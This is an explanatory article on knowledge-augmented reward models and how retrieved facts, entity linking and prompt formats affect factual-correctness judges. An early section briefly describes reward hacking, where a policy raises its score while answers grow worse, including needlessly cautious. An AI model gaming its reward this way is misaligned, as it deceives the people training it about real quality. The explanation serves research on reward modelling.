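# Knowledge-augmented reward models: judging factual correctness with retrieved facts, and how such judges go wrong

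## Reward models, and why they are given outside facts

A knowledge-augmented reward model scores a language model's answers using outside facts, which may come from a database about people, drugs or products, or from passages found by a search. Developers use the scores to train the language model, making answers that agree with the facts more likely. The approach extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT and its main rivals. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model receives only the question and the answer, which for many questions is not enough to distinguish a true answer from a well-written false one.

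### How a reward model learns from pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same question, and train a reward model to reproduce those picks. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards responses with higher scores. The term "reward model" has since widened to include any model or procedure whose score is used to train a language model or select among responses. Many recent reward models are judges, which are language models that read a response and return a verdict or a score.

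Comparisons are popular as raw material because telling a good response from a bad one takes far less effort than writing a good one. Turning them into a score requires a model of choice, and the standard one goes back to a paper by Bradley and Terry from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another equals its share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, the chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for question x becomes

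P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give 0.82 as well, since only the difference enters the formula. A score therefore means nothing by itself, and no point on the scale separates true responses from false ones.

To build such a model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.20 when the chosen response leads by 1.5 points and 1.70 when it trails by the same margin, so wrongly ordered pairs change the scores more during training.

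The policy comes next. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the model from which training started. E is the average over questions and the policy's responses to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

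The penalty is there because of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score should measure. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes its typical course. Early in training, the score and human opinion rise together, but later the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, for instance more repetitive or needlessly cautious. The penalty limits reward hacking but also restricts how much the policy can improve. It doesn't itself improve accuracy, because a falsehood that the starting model already produced with high probability incurs almost no penalty.

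### Why a fluent falsehood can win

A reward model without outside facts still has parametric knowledge, which is what a model retains from its training data rather than what its input contains. For famous facts this can be enough. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which a reward model built on Qwen3-32B, an open language model, scored answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" received the highest score, and the score dropped when the answer continued into "Rome, GA" or called Rome the City of Love. *KG-Hopper* (2026), a method for training small models to query a database of facts, goes further. When no reference answer (one known to be correct) is available, it lets a larger language model grade answers from its own knowledge.

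Language models have much less reliable knowledge of obscure subjects than of famous ones. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compared biographies written by ChatGPT with Wikipedia, and the share of statements that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. ChatGPT was writing in this test rather than judging, but a reward model made from the same kind of language model presumably has similar gaps in its knowledge.

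When a reward model doesn't know whether a response is correct, it still has to output a score, which then depends on whatever else it learned from the comparisons. Lambert points out that the chosen response in a comparison is often not correct, since it is only the better of two responses that may both be wrong. Raters may even favor the less accurate response. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), they often pick a confident answer with a small error over an accurate answer full of hedges. The paper makes this claim as part of a philosophical argument, without new measurements, but it is plausible for raters who have no time to look things up.

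Training on the pairs can spread the problem. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Bradley-Terry training fits the whole dataset at once. If most winning responses happen to be detailed or polite, the reward model may give detail and politeness more weight on every question, including those where they are irrelevant. Length is the best-known feature of this kind.

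Some evidence suggests that the errors that matter most, the ones language models make naturally, are also the hardest for reward models to catch. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, collected false answers both from language models answering normally and from models instructed to insert subtle errors. Reward models had more trouble with the natural mistakes. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, so the labels include its errors, but the result fits the suspicion that planted errors leave traces in the wording that ordinary mistakes do not.

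*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this reply, which reads like sensible caution, found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the error at once, because one of them put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot. A better judge would not have helped much without the passages, because nothing in the reply itself shows the mistake. On a larger collection of claims, access to the source raised the accuracy of three judges from just under 0.6 to just under 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

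### Adding the facts

The remedy is to replace the score r(x, y) with r(x, y, k), where k stands for the facts that a retriever, a program that searches an outside source, returns for the question and the response. Some judges run the searches themselves. In Chen and colleagues' system, k is a handful of web passages. A language model reads the question, the response and the passages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The extra input need not describe the world. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for software agents, and these models receive the list of available functions along with the conversation and the function call to be scored.

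The policy typically does not see k, which enters only after the answer is written, so it has to answer from its parametric knowledge or admit that it does not know. In retrieval-augmented generation, by contrast, the model reads the retrieved passages before it writes the answer. If the retriever searches on the text of the response, it can return different facts for two responses to the same question, and the formula becomes σ(r(x, y₁, k₁) − r(x, y₂, k₂)). Part of the gap between the scores may then come from the difference in retrieved facts.

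Much of the work on this subject takes k from a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts in the form of links between entities. *Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Explainable Reasoning over Augmented Graphs* (2019) gives the usual picture, with entities as points and attributes or relations as the lines between them. One fact is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Here is a complete, if tiny, knowledge graph about an invented architect:

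| Head entity | Relation | Tail entity |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marrow | year of birth | 1931 |
| Ilse Marrow | place of birth | Port Averil |
| Ilse Marrow | designed | Averil Lighthouse |
| Averil Lighthouse | year of completion | 1968 |
| Averil Lighthouse | located in | Port Averil |
| Port Averil | country | Canada |

The neighbourhood of an entity is the set of triples within a given number of links, or hops. The three triples that begin with Ilse Marrow's name are within one hop of her. A second hop adds the triples about the lighthouse and the town, so two hops cover the whole example graph. Real graphs have far more links per entity, so two hops can bring in many triples that are irrelevant to the question. An attribute lookup fetches only one named field of one entity's record. For example, looking up the lighthouse's year of completion returns 1968.

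Triples can also form a chain. Answering "When did workers complete the lighthouse that Ilse Marrow designed?" requires two triples, one linking the architect to the lighthouse and one linking the lighthouse to the year. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward that compares a model's reasoning with such a chain.

Suppose one response to the question gives a polished paragraph on Marrow's career and dates the lighthouse to 1958, while another reads "1968, I think." A reward model with no information about Ilse Marrow can compare them only on style, which favours the first. Adding a single triple with the 1968 date to its input gives it grounds to rank the second higher, but whether it does so depends on its training.

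### An early example: Factually Augmented RLHF

An early example of showing a reward model extra facts comes from work on images. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) started from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures but often described things that were not in them. They collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. They told raters to prefer the response with fewer hallucinations (statements with no basis in the image) and to consider helpfulness only when hallucinations did not decide the choice.

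In preliminary experiments this was not enough. Sun and colleagues had built the reward model from their own fine-tuned version of LLaVA, which was unreliable at interpreting images, and the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's responses. They also report that plain RLHF made answers longer but not more accurate.

To fix this, they inserted extra text between the image and the user's question in the reward model's input. The text was five captions of the same image from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, or, for one set of questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. The human comparisons stayed the same. The reward model received the added text both while it was trained on the comparisons and later while it scored the policy, because a model given the text only during scoring would not have been trained to use it.

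They also added rules to the learned score. On yes/no and multiple-choice questions, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one earned none. Unfinished responses lost 8 points. Longer responses lost up to 10 points on general questions and up to 40 on requests for a detailed description, but earned a small bonus on complex reasoning questions.

The measured gain was modest. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 questions to provoke hallucinations and had GPT-4 rate the responses on a scale that runs up to 6. The smaller of their two policies, with 7 billion parameters, scored 1.8 both before reinforcement learning and after plain RLHF, and 2.1 after the augmented version. They did not test the captions and the rules separately, so it is unclear how much of the 0.3-point gain came from the captions. The share of responses with a hallucination did not fall. It went from 0.67 before reinforcement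 learning to 0.68 after it in the smaller model, and from 0.55 to 0.57 in the larger one. The rating probably rose anyway because it is based on how informative the answers are as well as how accurate.

The captions in this experiment came with the dataset, so nobody had to search for them or had much reason to doubt that they described the right picture. Later text-only systems have to find their evidence. For example, to compute its reward, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences and asks a language model whether snippets from a source such as Wikipedia support each one. Including facts in the input also doesn't guarantee that the reward will favor factual accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-tested several such training methods and found rewards that in practice credited length, format or brevity.

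### Agreement with the record, and truth

Here, "the record" means whatever the outside source holds about a matter, and a "claim" is one checkable statement from a response. The record can support a claim, contradict it, or leave it undetermined. None of these outcomes is the same as the claim being true or false.

Researchers in this field define factual correctness differently, and they have mostly been open about which definition they use. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. Min and colleagues chose instead to ask whether a source that the user trusts supports the claim, partly because sources often conflict. Chen and colleagues define correctness as consistency with reliable sources and call their reward a proxy for actual correctness. The proxy depends on the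 quality of the source. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) notes that checking against reference texts requires relevant, high-quality texts.

If the record is wrong, a claim can agree with it and still be false. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose running text credited Sajid Nadiadwala with various debut-director awards for the film *Kick*, while a table on Wikipedia correctly listed only one. A search-based assistant had repeated the running text. A judge that saw only that passage would accept the false claim, an error called a miss. An error in the record can also lead the judge to reject a true claim, which is called a false alarm.

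The two rewards also differ when the source doesn't mention a claim. The same assistant wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities. His Wikipedia page mentions no donations, though he may well have made some. Under the rules of Min and colleagues, the claim counts as not supported and lowers the score, which discourages the policy from making such statements. Chen and colleagues check only for contradictions, so the claim would pass and the policy would be free to keep making statements like it.

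In the last case, the record is about something else. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography of "Dick Hanley" that mixes the lives of two men of that name, one from American football and the other a swimmer. When each sentence is checked alone, a record of one of the two men supports it. A score that averages over separate claims can therefore be perfect even though the paragraph as a whole doesn't describe a real person.

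## Retrieving facts about a response

Every sentence about Dick Hanley passed because a search could find a record of someone named Dick Hanley that supported it. The retriever makes several small decisions that determine which record the judge receives, and one wrong decision is enough to supply facts about the wrong person, product or event.

### From a sentence to a set of facts

Suppose a user asks about the Averil Lighthouse, from the small example graph above, and the response reads "Ilse Marrow designed it. She was born in 1931." To check the second sentence, the retriever must first resolve "she" to Ilse Marrow. It then finds the names in the text and matches each one to an entry in the source, a step called entity linking. This takes some care because the same name can refer to different things. Newspapers use "England" for both the country and its football team, which have separate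 entries in a knowledge graph.

Next, the retriever picks the relation or field that the claim is about, here the year of birth, and fetches the matching triple or a passage that should contain the fact. If it retrieves more than the judge can use, it ranks the results and drops the lowest-ranked ones. Real systems often merge steps. For example, a text search may put the name and the relation into a single query without choosing an entry.

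*Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes replies in a conversation. A small language model first rewrites the conversation with names in place of pronouns. In one example, two people are discussing the actor Hayden Panettiere and one asks whether "she" is in any other show, so the model replaces "she" with the actor's name. The system then selects the knowledge-graph triples most relevant to the rewritten text. Without the rewriting, the factual score of the replies fell by 1.46 points on one dialogue dataset and by 2.3 points on another.

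These differences are small and come from single runs, and the triples went to the model writing the reply, not to a judge. Another result is more relevant to judging: for ChatGLM-6B on the first collection, rewriting cut the share of statements that the judge could neither confirm nor reject from 48.7% to 37.9%. The paper treats this as an improvement in factuality, but the drop may only mean that replies that name their subject are easier to look up.

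### What each kind of source can settle

Retrievers draw mainly on attribute lookups, graph neighbourhoods and text search. Four claims about the invented architect show how these differ:

| Claim | Attribute lookup | Two-hop neighbourhood | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Averil Lighthouse dates from 1968 | Settles it | Settles it, but returns other triples too | Settles it if a passage gives the date |
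| Marrow designed a lighthouse in her birthplace | Needs three lookups | Settles it | Needs one passage that makes the connection, or several |
| Marrow quarrelled with the town council | Has no such field | Has no such relation | May settle it |
| Marrow designed only one building | Cannot rule out a gap in the record | Cannot rule out a gap in the record | Settles it if a reliable passage makes the same claim |

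A lookup returns almost nothing irrelevant, but the retriever has to select the right field. Even the right field may not be enough to refute a claim. *FEVER* (2018), which introduced a large collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, advised annotators that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer was not enough information to judge the claim "Shakira is Canadian," because a person can hold two citizenships. A person has only one year of birth, however, so a different year in the record contradicts the claim. The judge therefore has to take into account whether a field can hold more than one value.

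The choice between a graph and text depends partly on how many links the fact requires. In *Beyond Explicit Edges*, Gao and Metaxas (2026) argue that text search is often enough for questions of one or two links, because the question usually mentions or strongly hints at the answer's immediate neighbours. For three or more links, they expect a graph to help, since it can connect facts in separate passages. Their system sends easy questions to text search and uses the graph, which is usually several times slower, for the rest.

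Which retrieval method works best also depends on where the answers are. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using the same language model, Llama 4 Scout. On a set of questions about facts in a knowledge graph, the model got 61.5% right with text search and 66.0% and 67.4% with two existing graph methods. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, text search did better, with 16.6% against 10.7% and 10.5%. Wu and colleagues' own method, which builds a small graph for each question and corrects it through Wikipedia and Google searches, reached 68.7% on the first set and 37.1% on SimpleQA, though its access to Google makes the SimpleQA comparison uneven. These figures measure answering rather than judging, but a judge can only check a claim if its source contains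 the fact.

### How a neighbourhood grows

If every entity has 20 links, one hop brings in 20 neighbours, a second up to 400 more, and a third up to 8,000 more. In real graphs, links are less evenly distributed. The medical graph used in *LogosKG* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 407,000 concepts and 3.4 million triples, or about eight triples per concept, but a highly connected concept has about 33,000 neighbours at one hop, or 8% of all concepts.

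Cheng and colleagues write that a second hop from such a concept can involve more than a billion links. The whole graph has only 3.4 million links, so that figure, which is roughly 33,000 squared, must count the same ones many times. Two hops from a hub can still reach a large part of the graph.

Speed is the easier problem. With NetworkX, a widely used software library, an average query took 0.2 milliseconds at one hop, 94 at three hops and 1,511 at five. Cheng and colleagues' fastest version needed about 100 milliseconds for five hops. But a faster search still returns far more triples than a judge can use, and a strict limit on hops can exclude relevant facts. In the same medical graph, most correct diagnoses were within two hops of the patient's findings, but in a second medical graph, some were four or five hops away.

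The direction of the links also affects which facts are found. Cheng and colleagues' program follows each triple from head to tail. In the example graph, a search starting at the Averil Lighthouse would find its year of completion and its town, but not Ilse Marrow, because she is the head of the triple that connects them.

Some systems therefore select as they go. Gao and Metaxas have a language model pick the useful triples after each hop, and the search continues from those for up to six rounds. Others fetch first and rank afterwards, so the usefulness of the results can depend heavily on the ranking method. In an example from Chen, Gan and colleagues, a user asks for films starring the actor Chiaki Kuriyama. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, returned her given name, family name, birthplace and occupation. A method based on similarity of meaning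 did little better. Only their trained selector returned films, through triples such as (Kill Bill Volume 1, cast member, Chiaki Kuriyama). All three methods returned triples about the right person, but a judge could not have used the first two sets to check any of the recommendations.

### Searching from the question or from the response

Wu and colleagues' system starts its search from the names in the question. For example, one question mentions the pianist Dag Achatz, Leonard Bernstein and the *Symphonic Dances*, and asks which play the dances were originally based on. The search goes from those names to *West Side Story* and then to *Romeo and Juliet*. This is useful for a reward model because every response to the question is judged against the same facts.

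However, a response can include entities that are not in the question. If the user asks for a film with Chiaki Kuriyama and the response also names the director, Kuriyama's record may not list the director. The retriever then has to look up the film, whose title appears only in the response.

Searching from the response alone can mislead the judge in another way. Suppose the user asks who designed the Averil Lighthouse and the response is "Tomas Reed, an engineer born in 1940." Reed's record may confirm his profession and birth year but not mention the lighthouse, which leaves the claim that he designed it undetermined. A score that counts supported claims would then reward the response for two correct details even though Reed is the wrong answer. If the retriever had started from the question, it would have searched the lighthouse's neighbourhood, which contains the triple naming Ilse Marrow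 as the designer.

Searching for names from both the reply and the conversation retrieves more facts. The judge in Chen, Gan and colleagues' study splits a reply into claims, then looks for Wikipedia pages whose titles match names in each claim or in the conversation. It marks each claim as true, false or lacking enough information, and it agreed with human annotators on 78% of the samples from each dialogue collection. Using more names also creates more chances to link one incorrectly and gives the judge more facts to read. Judges that write their own search queries can choose in each case whether to draw on the reply, the conversation or both.

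### Accurate facts about an unsuitable product

Entity types and attributes can also show whether a response addresses the request. Suppose a shopper asks for a red phone case, and the assistant recommends a blue one and correctly describes it as blue. The response is accurate, but the case's colour attribute shows that it isn't what the shopper asked for. If the assistant calls the blue case red, the same attribute also reveals a factual error.

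Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Text Matching in E-Commerce Search*, built a relevance model around product types. A dumbbell is a good match for the search "gym weight", but a method that counts shared words can reject it and accept an unrelated product whose title contains the search words. Cai and colleagues extract the product types from each title and score each type against the search. A type matches if it means the same as the search or something more specific. For the search "phone case", "phone cover" matches, but "case" is too general. The product's score is the highest score among its types.

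On data from an online shop, matching the extracted names exactly gave 76.7% accuracy, and adding synonyms from a knowledge base raised this only to 77.7%. The learned matcher reached 84.8%, or 87.3% after more training on shoppers' click records. Cai and colleagues deliberately left attributes out, so their model would accept the blue case.

*SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes attributes in a system for the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A language model interprets the search and then the product, compares their categories and then their attributes, and gives a grade. During training, the category and attribute steps each earn a separate reward when they match human labels, and a reward model scores the two interpretations. If the search is for a red case and the product is the blue one, the model must mark the colour as a mismatch to earn the attribute reward, even if it has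 judged the category correctly.

### When the facts belong to something else

The sentence "Michael Jordan was born in 1956" is correct if it refers to the statistician and machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan. A retriever given only the name will probably link it to the basketball player, who was born in 1963. The judge then compares the two years and rejects a true claim. The error comes from the retriever, since the judge is right that the record it received contradicts the sentence.

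Other sentences about the statistician would get different verdicts when checked against the player's record. "Michael Jordan works on machine learning" should be marked undetermined, since the record doesn't address it, although a careless judge might reject it because the record describes an athlete. "Michael Jordan studied at the University of North Carolina" is false of the statistician but true of the player, so the judge would accept it. A policy trained on these verdicts would get more reward for mixing the player's life into the statistician's biography than for describing the statistician correctly. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* points out that some checkers cannot detect this mixture, because they give a claim the same verdict regardless of whose biography it came from.

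Errors are most common for entities that share a name with something more famous. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021), every retriever tested was about twice as likely to fetch wrong documents for a less popular entity as for the most popular one with the same name. Newer models still show this bias. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) examined reports of football matches in which "England" meant the national team. GPT-5.4-mini chose the country in several cases, even though the list of candidates included the team and the text clearly described a match.

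Linking can also fail when entries are closely related. In the same study, "Asian Cup" referred to the 1996 tournament, but the model chose the entry for the competition in general. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) found that its system sometimes chose a broader entry than the one the text referred to and sometimes a narrower one. The same mistake can happen with products. If a response gives the correct price of a phone with 128 GB of storage and the retriever fetches the entry for the 256 GB version, the judge will mark the price as wrong.

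Sometimes the retriever finds the right entity but the wrong relation, as with Chiaki Kuriyama's birthplace. *CypherBench* (2024), a test of language models that write database queries, found that models frequently reversed the direction of a relation. A relation can also have a looser meaning in the source than its name suggests. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) describes a triple that connects Dat Nguyen, Texas A&M football and the 1930s. The paper's system rejected it because Nguyen was born in 1975. The test set counted it as true, probably because the relation recorded only a loose affiliation with the team, not the years he played.

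Unresolved references, which include descriptions as well as pronouns, cause similar trouble. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the actress who made her drama film debut in *Friday Night Lights* also starred in a certain 2014 thriller. The claim was about Amber Heard, but the paper's system identified the actress as Connie Britton, so everything it then checked about the thriller concerned the wrong person.

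### How often retrieval goes wrong

Small error rates add up across the steps. Suppose a retriever links 95% of 1,000 claims to the right entry, then picks the right field for 90% of those. The judge then checks 855 claims against the right fact and 145 against a wrong one. Some of the 145 will still get the right verdict, by luck or because the judge relies on its own knowledge, but the retrieved facts don't justify those verdicts.

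Recent linking results are mostly below 95%. Polat and colleagues combined three ways of finding candidate entries with several language models that chose among them, and tested the combinations on nine collections of English text. The best combination averaged 88.5 on F1, a measure that is close to the percentage of names linked correctly. At 88.5% instead of 95%, the 855 in the example falls to about 797. The same combination scored 97.8 on obscure entities with distinctive names, but 83.8 on entities with a more famous namesake. An older type of system, which compares numerical representations of the name and the entries and picks the closest match, scored only 66.3 on entities with a more famous namesake.

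Some of the measured error may come from faulty tests. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* found wrong answers in the answer keys, including one that linked "Stefani" to Lady Gaga where Gwen Stefani was clearly the better choice.

Checking whole claims is harder than linking single names, especially when a claim describes an entity without naming it. About 30% of the requests that Pham and colleagues' system made to identify such entities failed. Human annotators examined 50 wrong verdicts at each of three levels of difficulty. They traced 37% of these errors to entity identification on the easiest claims, and 53% and 45% on the two harder levels. With 50 cases per level, the differences between levels could easily be due to chance.

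Systems that answer questions from graphs have similar weaknesses. *STEM* (2026) attributes 57.3% of its system's wrong answers to failed retrieval. Its figures also imply that retrieval failed on about 12.9% of all questions, and that the model still answered more than half of those correctly. The paper attributes these correct answers largely to knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Final accuracy can therefore make retrieval look better than it is.

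Numbers and conditions are particularly hard to handle in questions about products. *SAGE* (2026) analysed failed searches on a graph of Amazon products and found that the most common problem was turning the requested attributes into precise filters. Another 23% of the failures came from filters so loose that the search returned too many products. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025) names entity linking and the choice of relation as the two main problem areas at a large question-answering service. One user asked "Who won Paris", where "Paris" could mean the Paris Masters in tennis or the cycling race Paris–Roubaix.

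### Aliases, candidates and abstention

Some searches fail simply because the source uses a different name. In one *CypherBench* example, a model searched for "Natara River" in a database that listed the river as "Natara" and found nothing. Storing alternative names for each entry fixes this, but each added name can also be confused with another entry. Merging similar entries is riskier. Gao and Metaxas found graphs with separate, unconnected entries for "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". Merging "butterflies" with "female butterflies" could lead a system to conclude that all butterflies lay eggs. Gao and Metaxas instead let the search jump between similar entries while it works on a question, without changing the graph.

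Entity types can narrow the choice. If a sentence is about a football match, the retriever can restrict "England" to sports teams. Polat and colleagues instructed the model to prefer entries that fit the role and subject of the text, but it still chose the country. A fixed rule that removes entries of the wrong type before the model sees them might work better, but they did not test one.

A more reliable remedy is to keep several candidates. Gao and Metaxas link each name to the single most similar entry, which leaves no way to recover from a bad first guess except by moving on through the graph. Polat and colleagues measured how often the right entry came first in the search results, and how often it appeared anywhere in the top 16:

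| Search method | All nine collections: first / top 16 | Names with a more famous namesake: first / top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own search | 69.9% / 93.3% | 6.4% / 82.5% |
| BM25 | 65.7% / 90.4% | 12.3% / 84.0% |
| Trained search model | 82.0% / 95.1% | 66.3% / 95.4% |

When a person shares a name with someone famous, Wikipedia's search almost never ranks the right page first, but the page is usually somewhere in the results. A language model may be able to pick it out by reading the text around the name. Running a large model on every name takes a lot of compute, so *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) proposes having a conventional linker handle the easy names and pass only the ambiguous ones to a language model.

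When none of the candidates fits, the retriever should be able to reject them all. Pham and colleagues' system makes up to five attempts to identify an entity and, if they all fail, labels the whole claim as refuted. In a reward model, this rule would penalise true claims when the search failed. Marking the claim as undetermined avoids that, although the reward model still needs a rule for scoring undetermined claims.

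Language models do not yet abstain reliably. In Polat and colleagues' tests with BM25, the right entry was missing from the list for 9.6% of names. GPT-5.4-mini was right about 75% of the times it abstained, but it abstained in only about 45% of the cases where it should have. In the rest, it chose a wrong entry. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that Polat and colleagues had trained on 1,000 examples, abstained in 56% of these cases, but only 56% of its abstentions were correct. In a reward model, its more frequent abstentions would prevent some wrong verdicts but also leave more claims unchecked for which the right record was available.

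## What the judge is shown, how much, and in what form

After the retriever selects facts, a program writes them into the judge's prompt alongside the question and the response. The program can list triples one per line, turn them into sentences, lay out an entity's record as a table of fields, or paste in numbered passages, but each format drops some information.

### One neighbourhood in two forms

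Suppose the record of the invented lighthouse's town also gives its population, taken from a census in 1971. Part of the neighbourhood could reach the judge in either of these forms:

| Triples, one per line | Sentences |
|---|---|
| (Ilse Marrow, designed, Averil Lighthouse) | Ilse Marrow designed the Averil Lighthouse. |
| (Averil Lighthouse, year of completion, 1968) | It dates from 1968. |
| (Averil Lighthouse, located in, Port Averil) | It stands in Port Averil. |
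| (Port Averil, population, 4,200) | The town has 4,200 inhabitants. |

Both forms leave out the census year and the source. If a response says the town had 5,000 inhabitants in 1990, a judge reading either column may wrongly see a contradiction.

The triples show the direction of each link only if the judge knows how to read them. "Designed" is clear enough, but (Ilse Marrow, parent, Ada Marrow) could mean that Ilse is Ada's parent or that Ada is Ilse's. A program that turns the triple into a sentence has to pick one reading, and the sentence is just as fluent if it picks the wrong one. Sentences can also be less precise than triples, since "It dates from 1968" might refer to the start of construction, while the relation "year of completion" cannot.

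In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) discuss the same loss in claims taken from responses. Their example is the statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) omits the year and the exclusion. Their system attaches both to the triple as qualifiers, so that a judge can accept the population figure and still mark the year as wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the resulting scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 for an earlier system that used plain triples. The gain is small, possibly because many facts in a biography need no qualifiers.

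The source of a fact can be restored in a similar way. *FactNet* (2026) links statements in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, to supporting text from Wikipedia and its sister projects, so a judge could read the original sentence as well as the triple.

A sentence generated from a triple is no substitute for such text. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) describes a system that generates a sentence for every triple, because a Wikipedia search found no sentence for many of them. The paper warns that these sentences are not independent evidence, since a sentence generated from a wrong triple repeats the error.

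The prompt also needs instructions for using the facts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gives its judge either a list of triples or ten passages, each labelled as coming from Wikipedia or the web and cut to 500 characters. If the evidence conflicts, the judge must answer that it cannot decide. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the judge receives five sentences with their relevance scores. It must not use outside knowledge, and it must pay attention to numbers, units and words such as "approximately".

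### Triples or text

Most comparisons of formats measure how well a model answers questions from the supplied facts. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) gave five models either a Wikipedia passage or the triples that people had already written out for it, in random order. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.2% of one-link questions from the text and 75.5% from the triples. On three-link questions, it answered 17.7% correctly from the text and 25.3% from the triples. The other four models also did better with triples.

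However, this test favours triples. Dai and colleagues built the questions from the same triples, so the list contained exactly the facts needed to answer them, while the passage also included other material. A retriever has no such list when it looks up facts for a real response.

The format of the triples matters less, and the results partly conflict. In *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), JSON, which groups an entity's links together, averaged 0.42 across tasks, while Turtle and JSON-LD, two standard formats for graph data, averaged 0.35 and 0.34. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), Turtle, prose and tables all scored about 0.58 to 0.59, and JSON-LD was again near the bottom at 0.50. The gap came mainly from one-link questions. The paper attributes it to whether the format shows relations under readable names such as "located in", rather than to length,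 because one of the better formats needed almost four times as many tokens as prose.

Unlike a system that only answers questions, a judge must also recognise when the facts contradict a claim or do not settle it. *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small model can judge claims from triples alone. The system, built on Qwen3-8B, selects the most relevant triples around each entity and decides whether they support or refute the claim. It got 88.1% right on 9,041 claims about DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. Limiting it to a single round of retrieval and judging lowered accuracy by 18 points. Li and colleagues did not try the same judge on text, and their test had no claims that the facts left unsettled.

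*KG-Guard* (2026) provides further evidence that judging benefits from a graph. It trains a dedicated program to detect wrong answers to questions about a knowledge graph. Removing the graph lowered the program's F1 by 6.0 points, while removing the question's text lowered it by only 1.1. The program processes the graph's links directly, so the result doesn't show how well a language model would read them in a prompt.

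### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of a judge's input. Their judge missed the mistake about the cost of a second floor until it was given the retrieved passages. They used seven public datasets, covering retrieval-based answers, translation, news summaries, instructions, arithmetic, general hallucinations and the checking of single claims. In the main experiments, the same judge examined each output twice, and the prompts differed only in whether they included the material the output had to be consistent with, such as the article for a summary or the original sentence for a translation.

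The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kumar and colleagues repeated some tests with Claude Haiku 4.5. They also added Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable and far more expensive model, to see whether a better judge would still need the source.

They mostly report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false claims that the judge flags and the share of true claims that it accepts. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when most claims are of one kind. If 900 of 1,000 claims are true, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

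On 1,100 claims from eleven collections, the three judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Giving Gemini the document reduced the share of true claims it wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document its balanced accuracy was at most 0.022 higher.

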